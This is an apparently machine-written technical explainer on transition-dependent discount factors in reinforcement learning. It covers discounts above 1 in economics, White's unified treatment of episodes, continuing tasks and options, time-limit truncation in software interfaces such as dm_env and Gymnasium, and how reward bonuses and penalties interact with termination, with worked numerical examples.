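We can fix this by assuming that in every state at least two policies differ in utility. Because policies may depend on the starting state, we can then change the utility in any one state without changing the others, so the utility differences span the space. In a state where all policies have the same utility, the discount has no meaning in terms of the preferences, and we may as well pick a value below 1.

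### Discounts above 1 in economics

Economists use discounts above 1 to model periods in which households become unusually patient. In Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo's 2011 study of government spending, a discount of 1.02 persists from one period to the next with probability p and otherwise falls permanently below 1. In models like this, the temporary rise pushes the interest rate down to its lower limit of zero.

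Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, give a general condition, called eventual discounting, under which such models are well defined. It requires that, for some number of steps n, the average product of the first n discounts is below 1 by at least a fixed margin from every starting state. A constant discount below 1 satisfies this at n = 1. In the two-state example with p = 0.5, the largest average product is 1.2 after one step, 1.02 after two and 0.867 after three, so the condition holds at n = 3.

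Eventual discounting is equivalent to a spectral radius below 1. If this condition holds, rewards are bounded, and some continuity conditions are met, an optimal policy exists and the usual procedures for computing it converge. One pass of the computation may increase the error, but some fixed number of passes always reduces it. In the government spending model, the eigenvalues are the lower discount and 1.02p. The 2011 study considers values of p up to 0.82, so 1.02p is at most about 0.836 and the condition holds.

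Stachurski and Zhang also test a 2019 model of interest-rate risk by Hills and others, in which the discount fluctuates around 0.99875 and regularly exceeds 1. The model's spectral radius is 0.9996, just below 1. Larger and more persistent fluctuations both raise the spectral radius, because high discounts then tend to follow one another and compound. In one of their calculations, doubling the size of the shocks raises the stationary estimate of the spectral radius from 0.965 to 1.006, with the average and persistence of the logarithm of the discount held fixed.

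They also find that an asset-pricing model published by Albuquerque and others in 2016 fails a version of their condition adapted to its preferences. They estimate the spectral radius at about 1.013. The model might still have a solution, since they have not shown that the condition is necessary for preferences of this kind, which don't follow the affine recursion. But Albuquerque and others assume that a solution exists and never compute one.

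Later work extends these results. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) allows a separate non-negative discount for each transition between finitely many external states. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) applies a spectral-radius condition to a matrix that combines discounts with investment returns, and notes that their product may exceed 1 in any given period. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) proves that repeated updates converge in a game that either of two opponents can stop, even when rewards are unbounded.

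In Stachurski and Zhang's model, the discount depends on outside conditions that the decision maker can't influence. They leave open the case where it depends on her actions, as it does in reinforcement learning. We can answer this for finitely many states and actions. Suppose every transition has a reward of 1, and let w(s) be the largest discounted total that any policy can achieve from state s. If every policy that applies the same rule at every step passes the spectral-radius test, w(s) is finite for every state.

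If we measure the error in each state as a fraction of w(s), each pass multiplies the largest relative error by at most 1 − 1/W, where W is the largest w(s). This is because the remaining total after one step under any policy is at most w(s) − 1. In the two-state example with p = 0.5, w is 9 in x and 4.33 in y, so every pass reduces the largest relative error by at least a ninth, despite the discount of 1.2. Feinberg and Huang's conversion to a constant discount changes the unit of utility in each state for the same reason.

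None of this is necessary if the discount stays below some β < 1 in every state. Wang and colleagues prove that each pass then multiplies the largest error by at most β, and that a standard method that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy converges. Their proof assumes a finite table of values and a fixed discount function, so it doesn't cover their full algorithm, in which a neural network keeps changing the discounts as the value estimates change.

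### Errors when values are approximated

Since White's discounts never exceed 1, the total can be infinite only if the agent can go on forever without discounting. She assumes finitely many states and actions, that the policy has a unique stationary distribution (the long-run share of time it spends in each state), and that the policy takes at least one transition with a discount below 1. From these assumptions, she concludes in Lemma 3 that the spectral radius is below 1.

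Her proof also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other. This assumption is essential because, without it, an agent could take one transition with a discount of 0.5 into a final state and stay there forever with a discount of 1. All three listed assumptions would hold, but the spectral radius would be 1. The proof also relies on a formula for symmetric matrices, which transition matrices usually aren't. Eventual discounting gives a simpler proof. From any state, the agent has some chance of reaching the discounted transition within a fixed number of steps, so the average product of the discounts over that many steps is below 1.

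A small spectral radius is not always enough for learning. When there are too many states to store a value for each, programs often approximate the values by a weighted sum of a few features. After each update, a projection replaces the result with the nearest values that such a sum can represent. Updates that would converge without these projections may fail to converge with them. White therefore looks for a measure of error that shrinks on every update. She squares the error in each state, averages the squares weighted by the stationary distribution, and takes the square root.

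Let s_D be the largest factor by which one update can multiply this error. By White's Theorem 1, if s_D is below 1, the error of the learned values is at most 1/(1 − s_D) times the smallest error the features allow. The update has a trace parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the update relies on the estimated value of the next state, and as λ approaches 1 it relies more on the rewards that follow. With a constant discount γ, 1/(1 − s_D) is at most (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.

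White calculated s_D for a taxi that drives at random on a small grid, picking up and delivering passengers:

| Discounts | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.908 | 0.090 |
| Episodic taxi task | 0.989 | 0.903 | 0.086 |
| Extra terminations: from 10% of states, every path ends within five steps | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.009 |

She concludes that λ matters much more than extra terminations and describes the values with terminations as similar. But a small change in s_D near 1 changes the guarantee a lot. At λ = 0, the multiple is about 91 for the episodic task and about 10 with the extra terminations. These multiples bound the worst-case error, so actual errors may be much smaller.

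### A cycle that does not contract in one step

At λ = 0, s_D is not always below 1 under White's assumptions, contrary to her Lemma 1. A counterexample is the three-state chain she uses to illustrate episodes, with a policy of always going right. The agent moves from s₁ to s₂ to s₃ and back to s₁, with discounts of 1, 1 and 0. The chain satisfies all her assumptions, and each state has a stationary weight of 1/3.

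Suppose the estimates are correct except for an error of 1 in s₃. An update sets the value of s₂ to its reward plus the estimated value of s₃, so the error moves to s₂. The next update moves it to s₁. The third removes it, because the transition from s₃ to s₁ has a discount of 0.

| Updates | Error in s₁ | Error in s₂ | Error in s₃ | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.577 |
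| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two updates leave the weighted error unchanged, so s_D is 1 and the bound 1/(1 − s_D) is infinite. However, three updates remove any error, so the spectral radius is 0. The mistake in the proof is the claim that one discounted transition reduces the weighted average of every non-negative error by some common factor. In the cycle, the discounted transition reduces only errors in s₁. s_D is still 1 if the agent sometimes pauses in s₃, so the cycle's periodicity is not the cause.

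This problem has limited consequences. Theorem 1 is still true, but it requires s_D to be below 1, so it doesn't apply to the cycle at λ = 0. For λ strictly between 0 and 1, Lemma 1 is correct as long as the agent can get from every state to every other. The update is then a weighted average of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. No number of steps increases the weighted error, and a large enough number reduces it. In the cycle with λ = 0.5, for example, s_D is about 0.64. Lemma 1 also holds at λ = 0 if, from every state, the agent sometimes takes a discounted transition.

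Even in the cycle at λ = 0, the projected update has exactly one solution, although there is no general guarantee of how accurate it is. If there were two solutions, an update followed by a projection would leave the difference between them unchanged. Neither step can increase the weighted size of that difference, so neither could reduce it. A projection that doesn't reduce a vector's weighted size leaves the vector unchanged, so the update alone would have to preserve the difference forever. That is impossible because repeated updates shrink any difference to zero.

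A varying λ causes a similar problem. In an example that White credits to an anonymous reviewer, the discount is a constant 0.99, but λ is 0.9 on entering one state and 0 on entering the other. A single update can increase the weighted error by about 27%, although in the long run each update multiplies it by about 0.98.

White solves this with different weights, called emphatic weights. Each state gets its stationary weight plus the discounted weight that flows in from the states before it. In the three-state cycle at λ = 0, the weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An error that moves from s₃ to s₂ to s₁ then counts for less at each step. As a result, s_D falls to about 0.82, and the learned values are at most about 5.4 times as far from the truth as the best available approximation. White proves that emphatic weights also make every update a contraction when λ varies between transitions.

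## How does one discount function cover episodes, continuing tasks and options?

A transition-dependent discount can express episodes, continuing tasks and options, which differ in when later rewards stop counting. A discount of 0 on the last transition ends an episode. A constant discount, or a discount of 1, keeps a task going indefinitely. An option is a course of action, such as walking to a door, with its own stopping rule, and its discount is the probability of continuing.

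### The environment and the task

Once White has separated the task from its environment, the task has four parts:

- a set of policies, which may contain a single policy to evaluate or many to choose from
- a reward r(s, a, s′) for each transition
- a discount γ(s, a, s′) between 0 and 1 for each transition
- an interest i(s), a nonnegative weight for how much the state s matters to the user

The preference axioms determine the reward and the discount but not the interest. If the agent may use any policy and every total is finite, one policy is best from every state, so the interest doesn't affect which policy is best. The interest matters when the learner has to compromise, for example because it has too few features to estimate every state's value accurately. White usually sets the interest to 1 everywhere.

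### An episode as a loop

The three-state cycle in the previous section comes from White's example of an episodic task. The agent starts in s₁ and can move left or right along the chain s₁, s₂, s₃. Every step has a reward of −1, and going right from s₃ completes the task. The best plan is to go right three times, for a return of −3.

The classical description adds an absorbing state after s₃, where the agent stays forever and receives 0. This gives the right return, but the model has no way to begin a second episode, so in practice a program outside the model moves the agent back to s₁. White instead lets the agent go from s₃ to s₁ by an ordinary transition with a discount of 0, and sets all other discounts to 1. Going right from s₃ is then worth −1 + 0 × v(s₁) = −1, where v(s₁) is the value of the start state, so the return is the same as before without the extra state.

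The reward in this task is −1 on every transition, so only the discount specifies the goal. If the transition back to s₁ also had a discount of 1, every policy would collect −1 per step forever and none would be better than another. With a constant discount of 0.9, every policy would be worth −10. To describe the same goal without a zero discount, a designer would have to change the rewards, for example by adding a reward each time the agent completes the chain.

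### A learner at the end of an episode

Temporal-difference learning updates value estimates after each transition. It calculates an error,

δ = r + γ(t)v(s′) − v(s),

where v is the current estimate. To correct earlier states as well, it keeps an eligibility trace, which gives each state a weight according to how recently the agent visited it. On each transition, the learner multiplies the old trace by λγ(t), where λ is the trace parameter from the previous section, and then adds 1 to the weight of the new state.

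Suppose the agent always goes right, all estimates start at 0, λ is 0.9, and each update changes a state's estimate by half the error times that state's weight.

| Transition | Discount | Error | Trace for s₁, s₂, s₃ | New estimates for s₁, s₂, s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 1 | −1 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0, 0 |
| s₂ to s₃ | 1 | −1 | 0.9, 1, 0 | −0.95, −0.5, 0 |
| s₃ to s₁ | 0 | −1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | −1.355, −0.95, −0.5 |
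| s₁ to s₂ again | 1 | −0.595 | 1, 0, 0 | −1.653, −0.95, −0.5 |

The discount of 0 on the third transition removes the estimate for s₁ from the error, which is −1 instead of −1.95. It also clears the trace, so the second episode begins with weights of 1, 0 and 0. With a discount of 1, the weights would have been 1.729, 0.81 and 0.9, and errors in the second episode would have changed the estimates for states visited in the first.

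The same program can therefore learn episodic and continuing tasks, because only the discount it receives differs. White points out that episodic algorithms typically have a separate instruction to clear the trace, which programmers can get wrong.

### Why the discount can't belong to a state

State-based discounts apply when the agent arrives in a state. To end the episode in White's chain, we could try a discount of 0 on arrival in s₁ or on arrival in s₃. White shows that both give wrong values for a policy that goes right with probability 75%. The numbers are simpler if the agent always goes right after its first action:

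| First action | Correct value | Discount 0 on arrival in s₁ | Discount 0 on arrival in s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from s₁ | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Right from s₂ | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Right from s₃ | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Left from s₂ | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Left from s₃ | −3 | −3 | −2 |

Attaching the zero discount to s₁ gives the right values as long as the agent never goes left from s₂. But going left from s₂ also leads to s₁, so it seems to complete the task with a return of −1, compared with −2 for going right. An agent that maximizes return therefore turns back at s₂ and never finishes. Attaching the zero discount to s₃ makes the agent go back and forth between s₂ and s₃, because each arrival in s₃ looks like an ending.

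Only some arrivals in s₁ are endings, so state-based discounts need an extra state s₄ between s₃ and s₁, with a discount of 0 on arrival. A learner that uses features then needs features for s₄. If those features were unique to s₄, the learner would waste capacity estimating the value of a state that doesn't exist, and its estimates for other states might get worse.

White suggests giving s₄ either the same features as s₁ or all-zero features. All-zero features are safer when λ is above 0. If s₄ has the features of s₁, the trace enters the next episode with a weight of 1 + λ on s₁ instead of 1, because the learner has in effect visited s₁ twice.

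### Tasks that never end

For a continuing task, such as controlling the heating in a building, the simplest choice is a constant discount below 1, which keeps the return finite if rewards are bounded. With a discount of 1 on every transition, the return may be infinite for every policy worth considering, in which case it can't be used to choose between them.

The rule that Bowling and colleagues use can often still rank policies whose totals are infinite. Let Vₙ be a policy's expected discounted sum over the first n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if its Vₙ is at least as large for every n beyond some point. For example, suppose policy A earns 1 per step, while policy B earns 10 on the first step and 0.5 on every later step. B is ahead for the first 18 steps, they are level at 19, and A is ahead from then on, so A is better.

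This comparison agrees with average reward, the limit of Vₙ/n, whenever two policies have different averages. If policy A has a higher average than policy B, then for all large enough n, A's Vₙ/n is above the midpoint of the two averages and B's is below it, so A has the larger Vₙ.

When two policies have the same average reward μ, the comparison can still separate them by their bias, which is the limit of Vₙ − nμ. Suppose both policies earn 1 per step from the second step on, but one earns 5 on the first step and the other earns 0. Their biases are 4 and −1, and the first policy's total reward stays 5 higher.

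However, some policies can't be compared this way. Suppose one policy earns 2 on every step, and another earns 3 on the first step and then alternates between 0 and 4. The first policy's sums are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the second's are 3, 3, 7, 7 and 11. The lead changes on every step, so neither policy is at least as good as the other. Both have an average reward of 2, but the second has no bias because Vₙ − 2n alternates between 1 and −1 and never converges. The completeness axiom requires a ranking of any two lotteries over finite trajectories, but it doesn't guarantee that every pair of policies can be ranked.

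With a constant discount below 1, the comparison can also rank one policy above another with the same return. At a discount of 0.5, a policy that gets a reward of 2 now and nothing later has a return of 2, and so does a policy that gets a reward of 1 on every step. But the second policy's sum is below 2 at every finite n, so Bowling and colleagues' rule ranks the first strictly higher.

In an episodic task, the running product of the discounts falls to 0 when the first episode ends, and Vₙ stops changing. A policy that remembers earlier episodes could therefore solve the chain once, wander in every later episode and still tie with a policy that solves it every time. White avoids this because her policies depend only on the current state, so the agent behaves the same way in every episode. With history-dependent policies, a designer who cares about later episodes has to evaluate each episode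 from its own start.

### Several steps act as one

Options fit into the same framework because of a property of the affine recursion. Apply the recursion to two transitions with rewards r₁ and r₂ and discounts γ₁ and γ₂, followed by a trajectory h:

u(t₁·t₂·h) = r₁ + γ₁[r₂ + γ₂u(h)] = (r₁ + γ₁r₂) + γ₁γ₂u(h).

Two consecutive transitions with rewards r₁ and r₂ and discounts γ₁ and γ₂ are equivalent to a single transition with reward r₁ + γ₁r₂ and discount γ₁γ₂. We can combine the result with a third transition in the same way, and so on. For example, three steps with rewards 1, 2 and 3, each with a discount of 0.9, are equivalent to one step with reward 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.23 and discount 0.729.

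A constant discount does not stay constant under this regrouping. Someone who discounts every step by 0.9 must discount a two-step errand by 0.81 and a three-step errand by 0.729. If her agent chooses between these whole errands, it needs a different discount for each, even though she is equally patient throughout.

### Options

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced options in 1999 so that agents could plan with actions that last several steps. An option consists of a policy π, a function β(s) that gives the probability of stopping on arrival in state s, and a set of states in which the option may start.

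The usual model of an option o has two parts. If the option starts in s and takes k steps, where k may be random, then with a constant discount γ they are

R(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ]

P(s, o, s′) = the sum over k of γᵏ × (probability that o stops in s′ after exactly k steps).

The value of running the option and then continuing is R(s, o) plus the sum of P(s, o, s′)v(s′) over the states s′ in which the option may stop. An agent can use R(s, o) and P(s, o, s′) just as it would use the reward and discounted transition probabilities of a single action.

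P combines a probability with a discount. Suppose an option has a 50% chance of reaching x after one step and a 50% chance of reaching y after three, with a discount of 0.9 per step. Then P is 0.45 for x and 0.3645 for y. Dividing by the probabilities gives discounts of 0.9 for x and 0.729 for y, so the option's discount depends on where it ends.

Pitis's dynamic consistency rules this out if we treat the option as a single action. For example, suppose a later policy Π is worth 10 from x and 0 from y, while Ω is worth 0 from x and 11 from y. Before the option starts, Π is better, at 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 against 0.3645 × 11 = 4.01, but after the option ends and before the agent learns whether it is in x or y, Ω is better, at 5.5 against 5.

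But this agent discounts every step by 0.9, and nothing about its preferences is odd. The reversal happens because "after the option" refers to a different time in x than in y. This is a reason to allow discounts that depend on the next state, at least when actions take different lengths of time.

White's Proposition 1 states that every option can be written as one of her tasks. The task's only policy is π, its rewards are those of the environment, and its discount is

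γ(s, a, s′) = 1 − β(s′).

The interest is 1 in states where the option may start and 0 elsewhere. The proof consists mostly of matching definitions. A task can be more general than an option, because stopping may depend on the whole transition and the interest may take values other than 0 and 1.

The discount in Proposition 1 leaves out γ, so the value it produces has a slightly different meaning from the value in the usual option model. Suppose an option earns 1 per step and stops on each arrival with probability 0.2. The discount is then 0.8, and the value is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, the average total reward before stopping. In the usual model with γ = 0.9, the discount inside the option is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which gives R = 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57.

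Together, the two parts of the usual model give the value of the undivided stream of rewards. On average, the discounted weight left when the option stops is 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.643. If the agent goes on earning 1 per step, those later rewards are worth 10 when the option stops. Adding them to the option's own reward total gives 3.57 + 0.643 × 10 = 10. Stopping sets the discount to 0 for the option's own total, but the later rewards still count in the larger task.

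### Predictions with their own discounts

P is also a discounted sum, but of a signal other than reward. For an end state x, the signal is γβ(x) on arrival in x and 0 otherwise, and the discount is γ[1 − β(s′)]. A prediction of this kind, which can use any signal, policy and discount function, is called a general value function. Horde's predictions are general value functions.

The signal and discount determine what the prediction means. Suppose the discount is 1 until the robot reaches its charger and 0 on arrival. If the signal is 1 on every step, the prediction is the expected number of steps to the charger. If the signal is the electric current the robot draws, the prediction is the expected total charge it will use on the way.

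White gives an example in which the discount depends on the transition rather than the state. A taxi that drives into a wall stays where it is, so we can end the prediction at a collision by setting the discount to 0 when a movement action leaves the state unchanged. The state alone doesn't show whether there was a collision, because the taxi can also reach the same place safely. Suppose we also set the discount to 0 when the taxi drops off its passenger and to 1 for all other transitions. With a signal of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the prediction is the probability of hitting a wall before the drop-off.

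An agent can learn several of these predictions from the same stream of experience, even if it is following a different policy from the one they are about. This is easier when the predictions all use the same states, which is possible if the discounts depend on transitions.

### A subtask's discount may not be anyone's preference

The discount of 0 at a collision only marks where the prediction ends. It doesn't mean that anyone stops caring about the taxi when it hits a wall. Any reward and nonnegative discount define a consistent ranking of finite trajectories, as the converse of the theorem showed, so a robot with a thousand predictions has a thousand such rankings, but nobody need have the preferences they describe.

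An option's discount can come from the designer's preferences or from how she divides the task. If she discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, the discount of 0.729 for a three-step option follows from her preferences. A discount of 1 − β(s′), where β(s′) is the probability that the option stops at s′, depends instead on where she chose to divide the task. For example, she may have made the option stop at a door because doors are convenient places to choose what to do next.

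Treating such a discount as a preference can produce bad behaviour. Suppose one route to the door gives a reward of −2 and ends in a position worth 5, while another gives a reward of −3 and ends in a position worth 10. If the discount is 0 at the door, an agent trained on the subtask takes the first route. With no discounting in the larger task, the second route is worth 7 and the first is worth 3. White's taxi makes a similar mistake when its subtask ends at passenger pickup.

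*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a more recent example of a discount chosen for practical reasons. The method multiplies the ordinary discount by a continuation factor,

α(s, a) = exp(−λ × total violation),

where the violation measures how far an action breaks the safety constraints. Here λ is a penalty strength and not the trace parameter. With an ordinary discount of 0.99 and a violation of 0.5, the combined discount is about 0.60 at λ = 1 and 0.13 at λ = 4. The simulator keeps running after a violation, so the partial ending exists only in the objective.

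The theory behind this method requires only that α lie between 0 and 1, and the paper calls the choice "a modeling decision". The exponential form is smooth, which helps keep the learner's targets stable, but this doesn't show that a designer's preferences imply this particular α. Lowering the discount penalizes the agent only if the remaining return is positive. If the remaining return is −20, lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.60 raises the total by 7.8, so the agent gains from the violation.

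### Time limits

Most simulated runs stop after a fixed number of steps, which is easy to mistake for the end of the task. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used interface between agents and environments, distinguishes termination, where a run ends because of the state reached, from truncation, where a time limit ends it. In its example, a racing car stops after a certain number of laps. The agent should plan for exactly that many laps if the last one is a termination, but drive as though the race will continue if it is a truncation.

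When a deadline is part of the task, the time remaining belongs in the state, according to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), because the same position is worth more with a hundred steps left than with one. The agent may also have good reason to take more risks near the end. The final transition has a discount of 0, and the other discounts can be 1 because the task is finite.

If the time limit exists only so that the researcher can start another run, the last transition should keep its ordinary discount. The learner then bootstraps from the last state, adding its discounted value estimate to the final reward. Leaving out this estimate can change the learned values considerably. Suppose a task has one state, a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, so the correct value is 100. If runs last 100 steps and the learner treats each time limit as a termination, 1% of its updates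 use a discount of 0. This lowers the average discount to 0.9801 and the learned value to about 50.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* tests this on a small grid with two goals. An agent that treated time limits as terminations and could not observe the time learned the wrong policy for an indefinite task, while an agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to go to the more rewarding goal. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), bootstrapping at the limit also significantly improved results for simulated walking robots, whose runs usually stop after 1,000 steps. The improvement was largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often than the others.

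Time limits can also distort comparisons between algorithms. White notes that a short limit on each episode penalises an algorithm that takes a long time to reach the goal at first but then improves quickly. She suggests limiting the total number of steps instead, and letting each algorithm complete as many episodes as it can.

When a run is truncated, the data still needs a marker, separate from the discount, for whether the next record continues the same run. The last transition before a time limit might have a discount of 0.99, but the next recorded state is the start of a new run, which the transition didn't lead to. The learner therefore has to clear its eligibility trace even though the discount isn't 0, and bootstrap from the state where the old run stopped.

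### How software passes the discount

In DeepMind's *dm_env* (2019), a Python interface for environments, the environment returns an observation, a reward, a discount between 0 and 1, and a separate label for the step's position in the sequence after each step.

| Event | Position in the sequence | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | Middle | 1 by default |
| Termination | Last | 0 |
| Truncation | Last | 1 by default |
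| End of a prediction within a run | Middle | 0 |

The documentation warns that the discount does not determine when a sequence ends. An environment may return a discount of 0 several times in the middle of a sequence, so White's loop needs no special treatment. Sample code for imposing a time limit changes the label to "last" without changing the discount. The label can affect behaviour because some agents clear their short-term memory at the end of a sequence but not at a zero discount in the middle.

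An agent can multiply the discount it receives by its own constant. With a constant of 0.99, the defaults in the table give 0.99 for an ordinary step or a truncation and 0 for a termination. An environment can also return a discount such as 0.5, which would describe the sale of half a business. But the package's tests reject a discount of 1.5, so the interface doesn't allow discounts above 1, even where the total would be finite.

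Gym, the older interface that Gymnasium replaced, returned the same "done" flag whether an episode terminated or was truncated. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes the resulting errors. Of the first four tutorials that Google returned for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022, only the one from TensorFlow Agents handled truncation correctly. TensorFlow Agents returns a discount instead of a flag, and TensorFlow's *tf_agents.trajectories.truncation* sets it to 1 by default when a run is cut short.

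Gymnasium now returns separate flags for termination and truncation. These are enough to choose between bootstrapping and stopping, but they can't express a discount of 0.5. Other interfaces follow the dm_env design. InstaDeep's documentation for its Jumanji environments specifies a discount between 0 and 1 by default, and Waymo's driving simulator, Waymax, also includes a discount specification. Waymax defines a termination as an ending after which the remaining cost is 0.

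World-model agents need to predict the discount as well as receive it, because they train on trajectories generated by a learned model of the environment, where there is no simulator to signal the end of an episode. DreamerV2 has a discount predictor. Its successor, DreamerV3, predicts whether the episode continues and combines that prediction with a constant discount.

Small errors in such a prediction can greatly change the value over long horizons. With a constant discount of 0.997 and no endings, a reward of 1 per step gives a total value of about 333. If the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance of ending at every step, the combined discount is about 0.987 and the value falls to about 77.

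## What changes for someone who specifies a task?

Someone who specifies a task with a varying discount has to choose the rewards and discounts together, because both are part of what defines the task. In White's three-state chain, every reward is −1, and only the discount of 0 on the last transition marks the goal. The discounts also determine which changes to the rewards are harmless. With a constant discount below 1, a designer can add the same bonus to every step without changing the best policy, but if the agent can end the task, that bonus may make it avoid the goal.

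### Adding a constant to every utility

Adding a constant b to every utility leaves all preferences unchanged. For finite trajectories, the convention that the empty trajectory has utility 0 rules this out, but Pitis's prospects run forever, so nothing fixes their zero point and any b gives an equally good scale. Write u′ = u + b. Then

u′(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)[u′(h) − b] + b = r(t) + b(1 − γ(t)) + γ(t)u′(h).

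The discount stays the same, and the reward of each transition rises by b(1 − γ(t)).

With a constant discount γ below 1, this increase is the same on every step. Conversely, a bonus of c on every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For example, at γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 adds 100 to each value.

With a varying discount, the reward increase has to be larger on transitions with a low discount. After an ordinary step, most of b is still to come in later rewards, but nothing follows a termination, so the last reward must increase by all of b. A uniform bonus therefore adds too little to terminations and makes them less attractive than they were.

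Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel, which ends the task, and 0 for waiting. The discount is 0.9 on a waiting step and 0 on delivery. The designer then adds a bonus of 2 to every step, perhaps to reward the robot for staying upright.

| Plan | Original value | Bonus of 2 on every step | Bonus of 2 on waiting steps and 20 on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 10 | 12 | 30 |
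| Wait one step, then deliver | 9 | 12.8 | 29 |
| Never deliver | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With the uniform bonus, the best plan is never to deliver. This is true for any bonus c above about 1.11, because never delivering is worth 10c and delivering at once is worth only 10 + c. The last column uses the formula with b = 20, which adds 20 to the value of every plan and so keeps the original order.

You can also get the last column by replacing the termination with an absorbing state where the bonus continues. With a discount of 0.9 from delivery onwards, every plan again gains 20. Most software stops all rewards at termination, including the bonus.

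In an undiscounted task, 1 − γ(t) is 0 on every step except the last, so the formula allows no bonus before the last step. In White's chain, a bonus of 1 per step makes every reward 0 and all policies equally good, and a bonus of 2 makes the agent stay in the chain forever. A bonus on the last step alone is harmless only if every policy eventually finishes, since a policy that never finishes doesn't collect it.

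A uniform bonus can also reverse a ranking when no transition ends the task. In the Cliff Example, staying on the high path forever is worth 50, and jumping to the middle path and staying there is worth −2. If every step earns an extra 10, staying high is worth 35/(1 − 0.5) = 70. Staying in the middle is worth 10/(1 − 0.875) = 80, so jumping there and staying is worth 8 + 0.9 × 80 = 80, more than staying high. In general, a bonus of c per step adds c times the average total weight of a policy's steps, where the total weight is 1 + γ(t₁) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂) + …. The bonus leaves the ranking unchanged if this average is the same for every policy, as it is under a constant discount in a task that never ends.

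### Futures that are worse than stopping

With a varying discount, it matters whether a future has positive or negative utility. Suppose two transitions have the same reward and lead to the same future h, but have discounts of γ₁ and γ₂. Their utilities differ by

(γ₁ − γ₂)u(h).

The agent prefers the transition with the higher discount factor when u(h) is positive and the lower one when u(h) is negative, because a higher discount factor gives the future more weight. It therefore tries to prolong a task when the future is good and end it when the future is bad.

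Here "bad" means worse than nothing, since termination replaces the future with a utility of 0. If the agent can stop, the designer has to decide whether a future is better or worse than nothing. She never has to decide this in an endless task with a constant discount, because she can shift all rewards up or down.

Designers often make this decision by accident when they give each step a negative reward. Suppose the delivery takes 30 steps at −1 each and earns 10 at the end, with no discounting, for a total of −20. The robot could also reach a stairwell in 3 steps and fall down it, which ends the task with a penalty of 5. That totals −8, so the robot does better by falling. The designer has to raise the penalty above 17 to prevent this, and higher still in a larger building, where deliveries take longer.

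She can instead encourage speed by removing the penalty for each step and discounting by a factor of 0.99 per step. The delivery is then worth 10 × 0.99²⁹, or about 7.5, and the fall is worth about −4.9. A longer route lowers the delivery's value but never below zero, so a fall never becomes attractive. As a side effect of discounting, an agent facing an unavoidable loss does best to delay it.

### A soft ending for the taxi's pickup

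White compares two ways of ending the taxi's pickup subtask. Hard termination uses a discount of 0, while soft termination uses a small positive discount, so some of the later value still counts.

In White's version, each step carries a penalty of 1, except that successful pickups and drop-offs have none. Turning right adds 0.05 to the penalty, turning left 0.1 and going backwards 0.2, and these additions double when the taxi has a passenger. In the example trip, the taxi starts facing east. The passenger is two squares east and one square north of it, and the destination lies to the south. White computed the best policy for each choice of discount over many iterations, with a discount of 0.99 on all other transitions.

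With a pickup discount of 0, the taxi drives east twice, turns north and picks up the passenger. This route gives the highest reward up to the pickup, but the taxi then has to make two left turns with the passenger on board. With a pickup discount of 0.1, the taxi turns north earlier and arrives facing east. This takes one more right turn before the pickup, but the taxi then needs only two right turns afterwards. White reports a total reward of −7.7 for the trip with a discount of 0.1 and −8 for the trip with a discount of 0.

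These results are hard to reproduce from the penalties she lists. Both trips have eight moves, and their totals with turns included are −8.35 and −8.5. The extra turn before the pickup adds a penalty of 0.05, and the better position reduces later penalties by 0.2. A pickup discount of 0.1 shrinks that benefit to about 0.02, which is less than the penalty for the extra turn. On this trip alone, the pickup discount would have to be above about 0.26 for the taxi to arrive facing east. The order of the two totals and the reason for a soft ending are both right, but a designer shouldn't take 0.1 as a recommended value.

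The taxi does much worse when the discount of 0 belongs to a state, in this case being at the pickup point with the passenger on board. It picks up the passenger, then drives one square away and back forever, never delivering anyone. Every future in this task has a negative return, so the agent heads for a discount of 0 wherever it can reach one. Coming back to the pickup point cuts off all later negative rewards, and White gives the return for doing so as −2.6, which is higher than the return for driving to the destination.

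White also tested a range of constant discounts, counting completed trips over 100 steps in each of 5,000 runs. With several of these discounts, the taxi never got close enough to a passenger to pick one up. She attributes this to numerical imprecision, since a constant discount should in theory lead to the better route. The comparison therefore concerns how easily an algorithm can solve each version of the task, and does not show that a constant discount describes the task wrongly.

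Pitis suggests a related way to specify tasks, in which the agent first chooses among goals and then uses a separate reward for each goal. People may find it easier to rank goals accurately than detailed plans. But the taxi example shows that the value of reaching a goal can depend on how the agent reaches it. A designer has to include this dependence either in a soft ending or in the rewards for finishing.

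### Goals stated in temporal logic

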